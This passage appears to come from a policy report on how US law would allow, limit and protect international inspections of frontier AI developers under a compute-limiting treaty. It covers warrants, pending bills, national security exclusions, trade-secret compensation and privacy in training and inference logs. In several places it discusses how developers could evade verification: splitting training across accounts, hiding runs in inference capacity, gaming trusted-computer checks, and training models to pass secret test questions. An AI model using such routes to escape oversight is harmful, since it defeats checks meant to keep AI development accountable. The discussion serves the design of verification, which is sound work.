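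According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the theory behind the law is that companies know the most about the technology, so they should design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies should check their claims. So far the law does more to get companies to disclose evidence than to help government check it. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

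SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. None of the three laws appears to give officials the right to enter a company's premises. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that a consensus is emerging among lawmakers that developers should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks, which requires no site visits.

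State attorneys general can also demand records from AI companies under older laws. One example is the Texas law on business entities, which the state used against an aircraft parts maker in the *Spirit AeroSystems* case. The Fourth Amendment limits these officials just as it limits federal ones.

The state laws would still help a treaty inspector. The inspector can compare a company's published safety plan with its internal records, and an incident report can supply the specific evidence that a judge would want for an administrative warrant. But because the reports concern safety, a forbidden training run that went smoothly might never appear in one.

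### What the pending federal bills would change

Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they turned one part of it into the FRONTIER Act. Trahan has since revised that bill without Obernolte's formal support, and Senators Adam Schiff and Mark Warner have proposed bills of their own. On access, the proposals compare as follows.

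| Proposal | What the developer or data center would have to provide | Who would examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | A public safety framework; federal model testing stays voluntary | Anyone can read the framework |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Access for evaluations | Independent verification organizations |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Access for evaluations, and government approval before release | Independent verification organizations |
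| Secure AI Act (Warner) | Model weights and the software to run them, 21 days before release | National Security Agency (NSA) |
| Data Center Act (Warner) | Figures on electricity, water, backup power and land | Energy and environment departments, then the public |

Warner's Secure AI Act would create the clearest new power to test models. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that developers would have to give the NSA everything it needed to run a model itself. The NSA could offer guidance but could not stop the model's release. After a warning and seven days to comply, a developer that still withheld access would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. A year of fines would total at least $36.5 million, about four times the maximum under the nuclear inspection Act, but a leading developer could still afford it.

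The NSA's right would begin only when a company planned to put the model on the market. Enforcing a treaty that limits training would require access much earlier, because a developer could break the limit and then keep the model for its own use. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement has the same weakness. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside companies, comes closer to fixing this because it covers internal use.

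The Data Center Act would apply to sites that draw at least 25 megawatts, very roughly the demand of 15,000 to 20,000 H100s with their cooling, whether or not they run AI. Annual electricity figures could expose a provider that declared far fewer chips than its power use suggested, though they cannot show what the chips computed. The bill would also override confidentiality agreements that prevent disclosure, which would affect landlords and utilities as well as cloud providers.

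The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would leave the examination to private organizations. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes the idea, arguing that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology but a competitive market of verifiers could. Another government might trust those verifiers less than its own inspectors, particularly if the companies under review paid the verifiers.

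The Fourth Amendment may still apply if the government uses private examiners. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railroads as government searches because federal rules required or strongly encouraged them. Congress would be wise to let companies contest an examiner's demand before they face a penalty.

The Great American AI Act draft would add the least access and could remove some. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework proposed by then but judged it harmful on balance because of the suspension. If the suspension covered state reporting duties, federal officials would need equivalent reports of their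 own. The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would all leave stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim and colleagues.

None of the proposals in the table appears to give officials a general right to enter a data center. In July, King & Spalding thought Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the end of the session. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 would have to be reintroduced.

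### Could a foreign inspector come along?

No current US law clearly lets foreign or international inspectors accompany US officials into an AI company without the company's consent. The chemical and nuclear Acts allow international inspectors in, but only to check compliance with the treaties those Acts implement. Section 705 and the export control and FTC statutes authorize US officials and do not provide for foreign ones.

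Officials might try to bring a foreign inspector along as a technical assistant. In the early 1980s, the Environmental Protection Agency sent private contractors to help inspect industrial plants under the Clean Air Act, which gives the agency's authorized representatives a right of entry. Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether contractors counted as authorized representatives, and the Supreme Court never settled the question. Section 705 has no comparable phrase, so the argument for an outside assistant would be weaker.

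The assistant's purpose would also matter. In *Wilson v. Layne* (1999), police officers took a reporter and a photographer into a home while trying to make an arrest. The Supreme Court held that this violated the Fourth Amendment because the journalists were not there to help the officers. A Chinese engineer who helped BIS identify smuggled chips might meet that standard, but one who came to gather evidence for Beijing probably would not, unless a statute made that a purpose of the visit.

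American officials could instead inspect alone and share what they found with the foreign government. If the President considers the information confidential or the company has asked for confidential treatment, Section 705 lets officials disclose it only if the President determines that withholding it would be "contrary to the interest of the national defense". A president who had just signed an AI treaty might be willing to make that determination, but the company would then have to rely on the foreign government to keep its secrets.

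The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets the FTC help other countries more directly, by using its investigative powers at the request of a foreign law enforcement agency and sharing the results. The request must concern fraud, deception or similar practices, so an inquiry into the size of a training run would not normally qualify.

A foreign inspector inside an American data center could also create an export control problem. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even in the United States, and may require a license. The Commerce Department's rules already contain exceptions for the OPCW and the IAEA, and the department could write a similar one for an AI agency. It is less clear how its newer arrangements for frontier models would apply. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that the administration has not published its framework for those models,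 so it is uncertain whether companies may share them with foreign governments.

California could not make its own inspection agreement with a foreign government, because the Constitution forbids states from making agreements with foreign powers without the consent of Congress. For now, a foreign inspector's best way to get access is an invitation from the company, with an export license if the visit requires one. The company could set the terms and end the visit at any time.

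## National security exclusions and firms that do classified work

The nuclear and chemical inspection laws both let the United States keep international inspectors away from a site for national security reasons. A warrant can override a company's refusal to admit inspectors, but it can't override the government's. An AI treaty would almost certainly contain a similar exclusion. Several frontier developers and most of the largest cloud providers do classified work, so how much inspectors see could depend on the wording of that exclusion.

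### The nuclear exclusion

The obvious model for a national security exclusion is Article 1(b) of the US Additional Protocol with the IAEA. It excludes any case where the IAEA would gain access to activities of "direct national security significance" or to related places or information. President Lyndon Johnson offered inspections on similar terms in December 1967 to persuade industrialized countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections themselves.

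Congress built on the article in the 2006 Act. The Act's findings in the U.S. Code commit the United States not to allow inspections of such places or declare information about them. The United States may not list any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance in its declaration, or give classified information to the IAEA.

The Act also restricts environmental sampling, in which inspectors test dust, soil, air or water for traces of nuclear work. Sampling can reveal activities in rooms that inspectors never enter, and power readings at a data center could raise the same concern. Before allowing sampling, the President must report to Congress that it is necessary to help the IAEA detect undeclared nuclear activities in a country without nuclear weapons, and that it will not expose anything of direct national security significance. Under the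 U.S. Code, setting a good example for other countries does not count as necessary. This test is hard to meet because a sample taken in the United States will seldom help detect a secret plant abroad.

This wide exclusion did little harm to nuclear inspections because the United States is allowed to have nuclear weapons. It accepted the Protocol voluntarily, largely to encourage other countries to do so. NTI (2021), a nuclear security nonprofit, notes that the US Protocol therefore has a very different purpose from the standard version. An AI treaty would limit what American developers do, so the United States would be one of the main countries to inspect, and the same clause would leave a much larger gap in inspections.

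### The President's power to refuse a chemical inspection

Under the 1998 chemical weapons Act, the President can refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The only other condition in the U.S. Code is that the refusal must be consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons. The power covers both private and government plants, and both routine and challenge inspections.

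The Convention contains no such right. A country can shield sensitive equipment and papers through managed access but cannot turn away the whole inspection team. A president who used this power would act lawfully under US law but would probably put the United States in breach of the treaty. No president appears to have used it, but other countries could adopt the same exception.

The 1998 Act also bars federal agencies from requiring a company to waive its constitutional rights in connection with the Convention as a condition of getting a contract. Agencies may still inspect a contractor to check that it is doing the work they paid for. Contractors remain subject to treaty inspections but keep their right to insist on a warrant. A similar provision in an AI law would bar the Pentagon from making a developer agree in advance to admit treaty inspectors as a condition of buying its models.

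### Who decides, and whether a court can review it

The government decides whether to exclude a nuclear site before the IAEA learns that the site exists. At least 60 days before submitting a declaration, the President must send Congress the list of sites and certify that every agency with a security interest has examined each one. If a defense contractor might have to declare something, the Pentagon official in charge of the program assesses whether inspectors can safely have access. If they can't, the official writes a justification for excluding the site, under a procedure that the Department of Defense first issued in 2008. An excluded site does not appear in the declaration, so the IAEA may never know about the exclusion. A refusal to admit chemical weapons inspectors is easier to notice because the OPCW has already asked to visit.

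Courts would probably not review either decision closely. The section on chemical refusals does not provide for judicial review, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the usual statute for challenging agency decisions does not cover the President. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), it held that courts cannot review how a president uses discretion that Congress has granted. Courts can still hear constitutional claims, but a company spared an inspection has no reason to sue. A company also cannot easily demand an exclusion, because the 2008 executive order that carries out the nuclear Act creates no enforceable rights.

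To check the use of exclusions without involving judges, an AI statute could require a written decision for each excluded data hall, which would go to the intelligence committees and expire after a year. The nuclear Act requires a new security assessment of inspected sites only every five years, which is too slow for data centers that may replace their chips in that time.

### Which AI companies do classified work

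A company needs a facility clearance before it can handle classified information. Despite its name, the clearance applies to the company, including its ownership and senior managers, not to a building. The company needs separate approval to store classified information on its own premises.

The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Starting in March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. It has since moved to competitors, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a senior official's estimate in September that about 90% of this work had moved. By then, users of Maven, a military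 system built by Palantir, had tried newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit about military work by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

Cloud providers are at least as involved in classified work. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, covering every level of classification. They are four of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power.

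Classified systems run on networks separated from the public internet. The developer supplies a copy of its model, and the cloud provider and the Pentagon test it before use. The California court found that Anthropic could not change or shut down a copy once the Pentagon had installed it, or see what users asked it. Anthropic therefore could not show inspectors the military's inference logs. But the developer can do the original training on ordinary commercial machines, and inspectors would not need to enter a classified network to check that training.

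### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed how much power security law already gives the government over a developer. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of sensitive military systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

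Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions, and Hegseth chose the designation. He relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each in a separate court. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation under the first statute was illegal and that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could secretly interfere with models in military use.

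On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute, a 2018 law on supply-chain security. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority did not require a hostile motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for deliberate, deceptive sabotage. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, shares her concern.

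On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

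*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey 2026) notes that the appeals court deferred heavily to the Pentagon even though the 2018 law expressly lets a company seek review within 60 days. If a president refused an inspection under a section that gives no right to seek review, courts would probably scrutinize the decision even less. Lin's ruling suggests that courts might still step in if officials used an exclusion to reward or punish a company for its views.

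The ruling could also make developers afraid to cooperate with inspectors. The risks covered by the 2018 law include data extraction. If a developer let foreign inspectors copy records from its systems, the Pentagon might argue that this made the developer a supply-chain risk. Congress could prevent this by barring agencies from using a lawful treaty inspection as a reason for the label.

### When classified and commercial customers share a model or a building

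If a developer sells the same model to the public and to an intelligence agency, officials could argue that the weights are information "associated" with sensitive activities and so fall under a clause like Article 1(b). Their concern would be genuine, because foreign inspectors who tested the commercial version thoroughly might learn how to deceive the agency's copy. But foreign governments can already learn some of this by opening an account.

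A narrower exclusion would cover the agency's copy of the model, its logs and any further training on classified data. The original model and its training records would stay open to inspection. Otherwise, a developer could shield its whole training history from inspection by selling one copy to the government.

Classified machines may be kept in a separate locked room but share power, cooling and a loading dock with commercial data halls. If the exclusion covered every location associated with classified work, officials could apply it to the whole site.

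If Congress copied the nuclear Act's rule on current and former Energy Department sites, officials might exclude a purely commercial cluster from inspection because it stood on one of those sites. In July 2025 the department chose four of its sites for AI data centers that private companies would build. They include Oak Ridge and Savannah River, which produced material for nuclear weapons.

### Could the exclusion cover most frontier AI?

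If one classified contract were enough to exclude a whole company or site, inspectors would see little of American frontier AI. The US government could extend the exclusion by placing a few classified racks in every large data center. China could do the same using its broad state secrets law. There are three ways to limit this loss of access.

The first is to exclude rooms rather than whole firms. The exclusion would apply to a marked space with its own network, and everything outside it would stay open to inspection. Excluding whole firms would also be unstable, since Anthropic went from being a major supplier of classified AI to supplying almost none within months. The government has already accepted a similar distinction in the supply-chain dispute. Its lawyers told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude in their work for other customers, according to Wiley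 Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

The second is to declare how many chips each excluded room holds, without revealing what the chips are used for. The nuclear Act, by contrast, keeps excluded sites out of the declaration altogether. Other countries could roughly check the total by subtracting the chips inspectors had counted elsewhere from the number manufacturers had sold. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the narrow supply chain to searching for secret data centers.

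How much this helps depends on the treaty's training limit. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100 chips in an excluded room would reach their proposed ceiling of 10^24 operations in about 12 days, but would need more than three years to reach 10^26, the threshold in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. Under the lower limit, the treaty would have to allow only tiny excluded rooms or give inspectors some way to check what happens inside them.

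The third is to inspect the boundary of the room. Inspectors would stay outside and check what crosses it.

| What inspectors check at the boundary | What they learn | What it might give away |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers of chips going in and out | Whether the declared number is right | The size of the military's computing capacity |
| The room's power supply | Whether the power use fits that number | When military activity rises |
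| The capacity of outgoing network cables | Whether the chips could join a training run elsewhere | Little, if inspectors do not read the traffic |

The power readings are the most sensitive, so officials might release only monthly totals. The cable check suits classified systems well because they already have few outside connections.

Boundary checks cannot show whether the chips inside are training a model on their own. To make that harder, the chips could be divided into small groups with slow connections between them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with outside connections that could carry answers to users but not the much larger flows of data needed for training across groups. Someone, presumably a cleared American official, would have to check the cabling inside the room, and the other side would have to trust that person. By the same arithmetic as before,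 a single group of 128 H100s could still reach 10^24 operations in about three months, although 10^26 would take about 25 years.

None of these limits would hold if Congress also copied the President's power to refuse inspection of "any facility". An AI Act would need to confine that power to the marked rooms, so that a president could not use it to keep inspectors out of the commercial halls next door.

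## Protecting trade secrets and model weights from inspectors

Even if a treaty keeps inspectors out of classified rooms, a developer may fear that they will learn its commercial secrets and pass them to a competitor or a foreign army. Chemical companies had similar fears in the 1990s. Negotiators and Congress responded with rules on what inspectors may see, what they may take away and who pays if a secret gets out. An AI law could borrow many of these rules, but they protect model weights less well than other secrets.

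### What the chemical weapons treaty promises

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows OPCW inspectors to request only the information they need for their task. They may not record anything they come across that is unrelated to compliance, and their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. Sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked up at the plant. Inspectors must keep what they learn secret even after they leave the job, and they sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after their employment ends.

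The host country can point out equipment, documents or areas that are sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. In a challenge inspection, it can also use managed access, shielding unrelated secrets while inspectors check what they came for. The Convention's examples include removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers and letting inspectors pick a sample of rooms at random. Chemical analysis can be limited to checking whether a listed chemical is present. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way.

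Random selection would work just as well for racks of chips, but logging off the computers would not, because AI inspectors often need to check what the computers are running.

These protections belong to governments, not companies. The host government decides what to label confidential, and the OPCW can release information with that government's consent, without asking the company. A company that distrusts a particular inspector must also rely on its government to reject that person. Under the U.S. Code, a president deciding whether to reject an inspector must give great weight to a reasonable belief that the person would endanger national security or the country's "economic well-being", and no court can review a rejection.

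### Records and samples

The chemical weapons Act closes several kinds of data to inspectors unless the Convention requires access to them. The nuclear Act has nearly the same list. Some of these exclusions would cause trouble in an AI inspection:

| Data or search closed to chemical inspectors | What AI inspectors could lose |
|---|---|
| Research data | Training code and records of past runs |
| Financial and pricing data | Cloud invoices showing how many chip-hours a customer bought |
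| Sales data, except shipments | Contracts for computing power, though chip deliveries would stay open |
| Personnel data | The names of staff who worked on a training run |
| Searches of staff and their cars as they leave | The exit checks in the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website |

The research exclusion alone would defeat many AI inspections. An AI treaty should therefore list the records that inspectors need, so that inspectors can see them under the exception for records "required by" the treaty.

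The Act also forbids sending samples taken in the United States to a laboratory abroad, and the plant's owner decides whether its own staff or the inspectors take the sample. The closest AI equivalent of a sample is a copy of the weights or logs. A ban on exporting copies would be too weak, because someone could send a file from a laboratory in Virginia to another country within hours. Requiring that copies never leave the company's premises would be safer.

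### Secrecy inside the US government

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies. The U.S. Code exempts from these requests confidential business information that the government obtains under the chemical weapons treaty. An official who knowingly leaks it faces up to five years in prison. The nuclear Act's exemption is broader and covers all information the government acquires under that Act or the Additional Protocol.

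The chemical exemption has large exceptions. Congressional committees can ask for the information, and the government can publish it in the national interest, normally after 30 days' notice and a hearing if the company objects. Officials must also share it with other federal agencies to enforce "this chapter or any other law". Environmental officials can therefore receive information from inspections they may not join. AI developers would probably object to a similar clause, because officials investigating competition or consumer protection cases could obtain their training records. Congress could limit sharing to enforcement of the AI treaty and of laws against serious crimes.

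### When forced disclosure requires compensation

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the clause protects trade secrets that state law recognizes as property. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on test data that it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell its pesticides. Federal pesticide law let the EPA publish much of the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

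Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on the law in force when it submitted the data. From October 1978, the law specified how the agency could use and disclose companies' data. Monsanto submitted data under those terms in return for permission to sell, so the government owed it nothing. Before October 1972, the law did not guarantee secrecy, and Monsanto could not assume it in an industry that had long faced public concern and regulation. Between those dates, the law explicitly guaranteed protection for trade secrets, and breaking that guarantee could be a taking.

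A secrecy promise in an AI inspection law would therefore give developers a legal claim against the government if it broke the promise. Congress could avoid most claims by warning developers that the government would share their secrets, but the warning would give developers a strong reason to refuse consent.

Monsanto lost on the later data because the U.S. Supreme Court treated its submission as part of a voluntary exchange. The Court limited that reasoning in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a program requiring raisin growers to give the government up to 47% of their crop. The government argued that growers had accepted this by choosing to sell raisins. The Court replied that selling produce is "not a special governmental benefit that the Government may hold hostage", as quoted in the case summary *Takings Clause*, and contrasted raisins with hazardous pesticides.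 A developer would compare its models to raisins, and the government would compare them to pesticides, citing developers' own warnings about the dangers of AI.

Developers could also cite the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts required tobacco companies to submit the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity, and the state could publish the lists if doing so might reduce health risks. Two of the three judges found a taking, though for different reasons. The companies never challenged a similar Texas law, which required the state to keep trade secrets confidential. An AI inspection would resemble the Texas system if only a few inspectors saw the secrets, but it would resemble the Massachusetts system if every treaty member received them.

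| What happens | Developer's chance of compensation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors read training records on site and keep them secret | Low | The developer keeps its advantage over competitors |
| The government promises secrecy, then gives the records to a competitor | High | This breaks an explicit promise, as in *Monsanto* |
| A licensing law warns developers that other countries will receive their training code | Uncertain | *Monsanto* helps the government; *Horne* and *Philip Morris* help the developer |
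| The same law covers models that developers have already trained | Somewhat better | Developers had no warning when they invested |
| Inspectors report a forbidden training run and customers leave | Very low | The loss does not come from a competitor using the secret |

The last row follows from a footnote in *Monsanto*. If published data reveals a product's harmful side effects and sales fall, the lost sales do not mean the government has taken a trade secret.

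A takings claim would rarely stop an inspection. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Monsanto could not get an injunction against a disclosure authorized by law if it could sue the federal government for compensation afterwards. The tobacco companies did get an injunction, but they were suing a state.

xAI has already made this argument against a California statute that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. In March 2026 a federal court refused to block the law while the case continued. It found that xAI was unlikely to win its takings claim as presented, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge criticized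 xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". A developer that challenges an inspection will need to show which secret it would lose and what that secret is worth.

Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries of their training data. He adds that laws are less vulnerable to takings claims if they require companies to give information to regulators and limit its publication.

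### Entry and monitoring equipment

Sending inspectors onto private land can also be a taking, even if they learn no secrets. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organizers a right to enter their farms. According to the Environmental, Natural Resources, & Energy Law Blog, the majority said that health and safety inspections will generally not be takings when access is a condition of a permit or license. Justice Stephen Breyer worried in dissent that many ordinary inspections might still be at risk. Requiring a license for large clusters would help the government defend inspections against takings claims, but frontier developers do not currently need one.

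Requiring a data center to keep cameras, seals or meters on site raises a separate problem, because it could be a taking of property. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord accept a cable box on her roof, even though she could have avoided the requirement by no longer renting out apartments. The data center's owner might therefore have a claim even if the equipment were only a condition of a license. But a meter takes up little room, so the compensation would probably be small.

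### Who pays when an inspector leaks a secret

A company would have trouble suing an inspector who leaked its secrets, or the inspector's employer, the OPCW. Under the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff. Its director-general can waive an inspector's immunity after a serious breach, but a company cannot force a waiver. The five-year prison term for leaks also applies to OPCW staff, though a prosecutor would probably need the same waiver.

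Without a special law, a takings claim against the United States might fail as well, because the inspector works for an international body and had no authority to leak anything. Congress dealt with this in the chemical weapons Act. The U.S. Code treats inspectors' actions as those of the United States and bars the government from claiming sovereign immunity, its usual protection against lawsuits. A claim for a stolen secret works as follows:

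1. The company tells the government that it intends to sue, at least a year before filing. The government spends that year seeking redress through diplomacy and other means.
2. In the Court of Federal Claims, the company presents initial evidence that an inspector's actions led to the unauthorized disclosure or theft of its information.
3. The government must then disprove the claim. The court considers, among other things, what the information was worth and whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time.

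AI companies would find the last factor hard to use. Competing developers often reach similar capabilities within months, so a rival's sudden progress proves little. The year's wait is also long, because the model may be outdated by then.

The company can also sue any foreign person or business that obtained its property through an inspector's wrongdoing. This might be the most useful remedy against a foreign AI developer with assets in the United States.

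Congress wanted the government to recover what it paid. The Act requires sanctions for at least ten years on the inspector responsible and on foreign companies that knowingly helped disclose the secrets. A foreign government that knowingly helped faces sanctions for at least five years, including a ban on US landings by airlines it owns. Sanctions on China would therefore stop its state-owned airlines from flying to the United States. The President can waive sanctions on a country for national security reasons and would be under great pressure to do so.

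### Why weights are harder to protect than a formula

A thief who copies model weights has the complete product, can run it on rented chips, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. A competitor that steals a chemical formula still needs a plant, raw materials and people who know the process. Tobacco companies had worked out the chemical composition of rival brands and still could not reproduce them. Stolen weights could also be useful to an army, so compensation for lost sales would not cover the harm to national security.

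Unlike a secret formula, model weights are too large for an inspector to memorize any useful part of them from a screen. They are still easy to carry, since a model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Training methods are easier to remember. An experienced engineer could retain the important idea in a few pages of code and use it years later at another company, perhaps without noticing. The weight files therefore need technical barriers, while the methods need limits on who reads the code and where that person works next.

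### Viewing and testing without taking a copy

On-site viewing is the simplest option, and US courts already use it. In copyright lawsuits against OpenAI, the authors' lawyers agreed in 2024 to examine training data at the company's office, on a secured computer without internet access. Treaty inspectors could read training records in the same way, leaving their phones outside and letting a US official check their notes. This protects the files well, but inspectors could still learn the company's methods by reading the code.

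To test a model, inspectors can leave the weights on the developer's machines and see only the answers. The Commerce Department's center for testing frontier models, CAISI (renamed CAISSI in 2026), tests models with developers' consent. An adversarial inspection would need extra steps:

1. When training ends, the developer computes a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and gives it to the inspectors.
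2. The developer later loads the model onto its own machine, and equipment that the inspectors trust checks the hash.
3. Inspectors submit their questions through a connection that is too slow to carry the weights out.

Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had begun limiting the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At 10 kilobytes per second, which is ample for text answers, a terabyte would take more than three years to transfer out. If a developer submits a hash of its model file, inspectors can later check that the file has not changed. They cannot tell from the hash alone whether the developer submitted it for the right model. Inspectors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train its next model to pass.

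### Sealed equipment and trusted computers

Inspectors could use cameras and seals in data centers, as they already do at nuclear sites, without seeing any weights. Some AI chips, including Nvidia's since the H100, also have a protected mode that encrypts data in use and produces a signed statement of which software is running. This mode was designed mainly to protect a cloud customer's data, but in a treaty inspection the company under suspicion owns the machine and can open the server. Academic researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access could extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD servers using equipment that cost under $1,000, and that this also undermined Nvidia's protected mode.

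The most ambitious design is a computer that both sides trust and that tells inspectors only yes or no. Scher and Thiergart's suggestion of re-running part of the declared work could use one:

1. Both sides agree on the design and build several identical machines. Inspectors randomly choose one to use and others to take apart and examine.
2. The developer loads its code, its data and two saved copies of the model from different points in training. Nobody else sees these files.
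3. Inspectors randomly choose which stretch of training to check. The machine repeats it from the earlier copy and compares the result with the later one.
4. The machine reports whether they match. It stays in the building, and the developer erases or destroys its memory.

At the chip speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a machine with 16 H100s could repeat a thousandth of a 10^24-operation run in about 17 hours. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, and a terabyte of weights contains eight trillion bits, so even thousands of answers would reveal almost nothing about the weights.

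This remains a research proposal for AI. Repeating a training step on AI chips can give slightly different results, so the machine has to allow small differences, which a cheat might exploit. It also checks only the work the developer declares, and does not check for undeclared work on other chips.

Nuclear disarmament researchers have worked on the same idea for decades. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment to confirm that a container held weapons plutonium without revealing the weapon's design. Britain and Norway later built a prototype that showed a red or green light. No treaty has used such a device to verify warheads, partly because each side feared the other might have tampered with it.

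### Objections and replies

No frontier developer appears to have published a detailed objection to treaty inspections. The closest is xAI's complaint that California's law gives competitors "a roadmap" to how it trains its models. This is a strong objection to publishing training methods, but a weaker one to showing them to a few inspectors bound to secrecy. The objection is stronger if those inspectors can later join a competitor, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues' pay figures suggest they might want to. The Confidentiality Annex does not prevent this, so an AI treaty would need a waiting period before inspectors could join a competitor, and probably higher pay for them.

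Verification researchers propose two main ways to protect trade secrets during inspections. One is the indirect verification described by Harack and colleagues, in which only a domestic regulator would see the secrets. The other is to use a trusted computer, so that inspectors would not need to read the code at all.

A developer could object that a trusted computer is a security risk, because it puts equipment partly designed by a rival government next to the weights. Random selection and dismantling reduce that risk, but they cannot rule out a flaw present in every unit. The developer could ask to keep the machine in a shielded room with no outside connection and have its own staff carry the answer out on paper. The inspectors would then need proof that the staff had not changed the answer, which the machine could provide by adding a digital signature.

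## Users' data in training and inference logs

A trusted computer could protect a developer's secrets, but the records that inspectors want also contain information about people who have nothing to do with the treaty. Privacy law restricts some of these records far more than others.

| Record | Question it can help answer | Personal data it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Chip usage records | Did any customer use enough computing power to break the limit? | Names, email addresses, network addresses and payment details of account holders |
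| Training run records | How many operations did a particular run take? | Names of the engineers who worked on it |
| Training data | Did the developer train on forbidden material? | Posts, photographs and sometimes medical or financial details of anyone whose data the developer collected |
| Conversations with users | What do people use the model for? | Whatever users typed, including passwords and health problems |

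### What inspectors can learn without reading anyone's words

If the treaty limits only the size of training runs, inspectors can get most of the information they need from records of chip usage and training runs. A run needs about 280,000 chip-hours to reach the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. A cloud provider could add up each customer's chip-hours over six months, and inspectors could set aside every customer far below that figure. They would also need to know which accounts share an owner, because a developer could split a run among several accounts.

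For the remaining customers, inspectors could use the training run records. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the short pieces of text it trains on. A model with 10 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would take about 6 × 10^23 operations, under the ceiling. One with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^24, about six times the ceiling. Inspectors need these two numbers and some assurance that they are true, but not the text itself.

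A developer might say that it used its chips to answer users rather than to train models. Producing an answer takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so inspectors could check this by comparing the chip-hours with the total number of tokens the model handled. The check is rough because chips that serve users often run well below their top speed, and a developer could hide some training in the gap. A trusted computer could narrow this gap by re-running a small random sample of conversations without anyone reading them.

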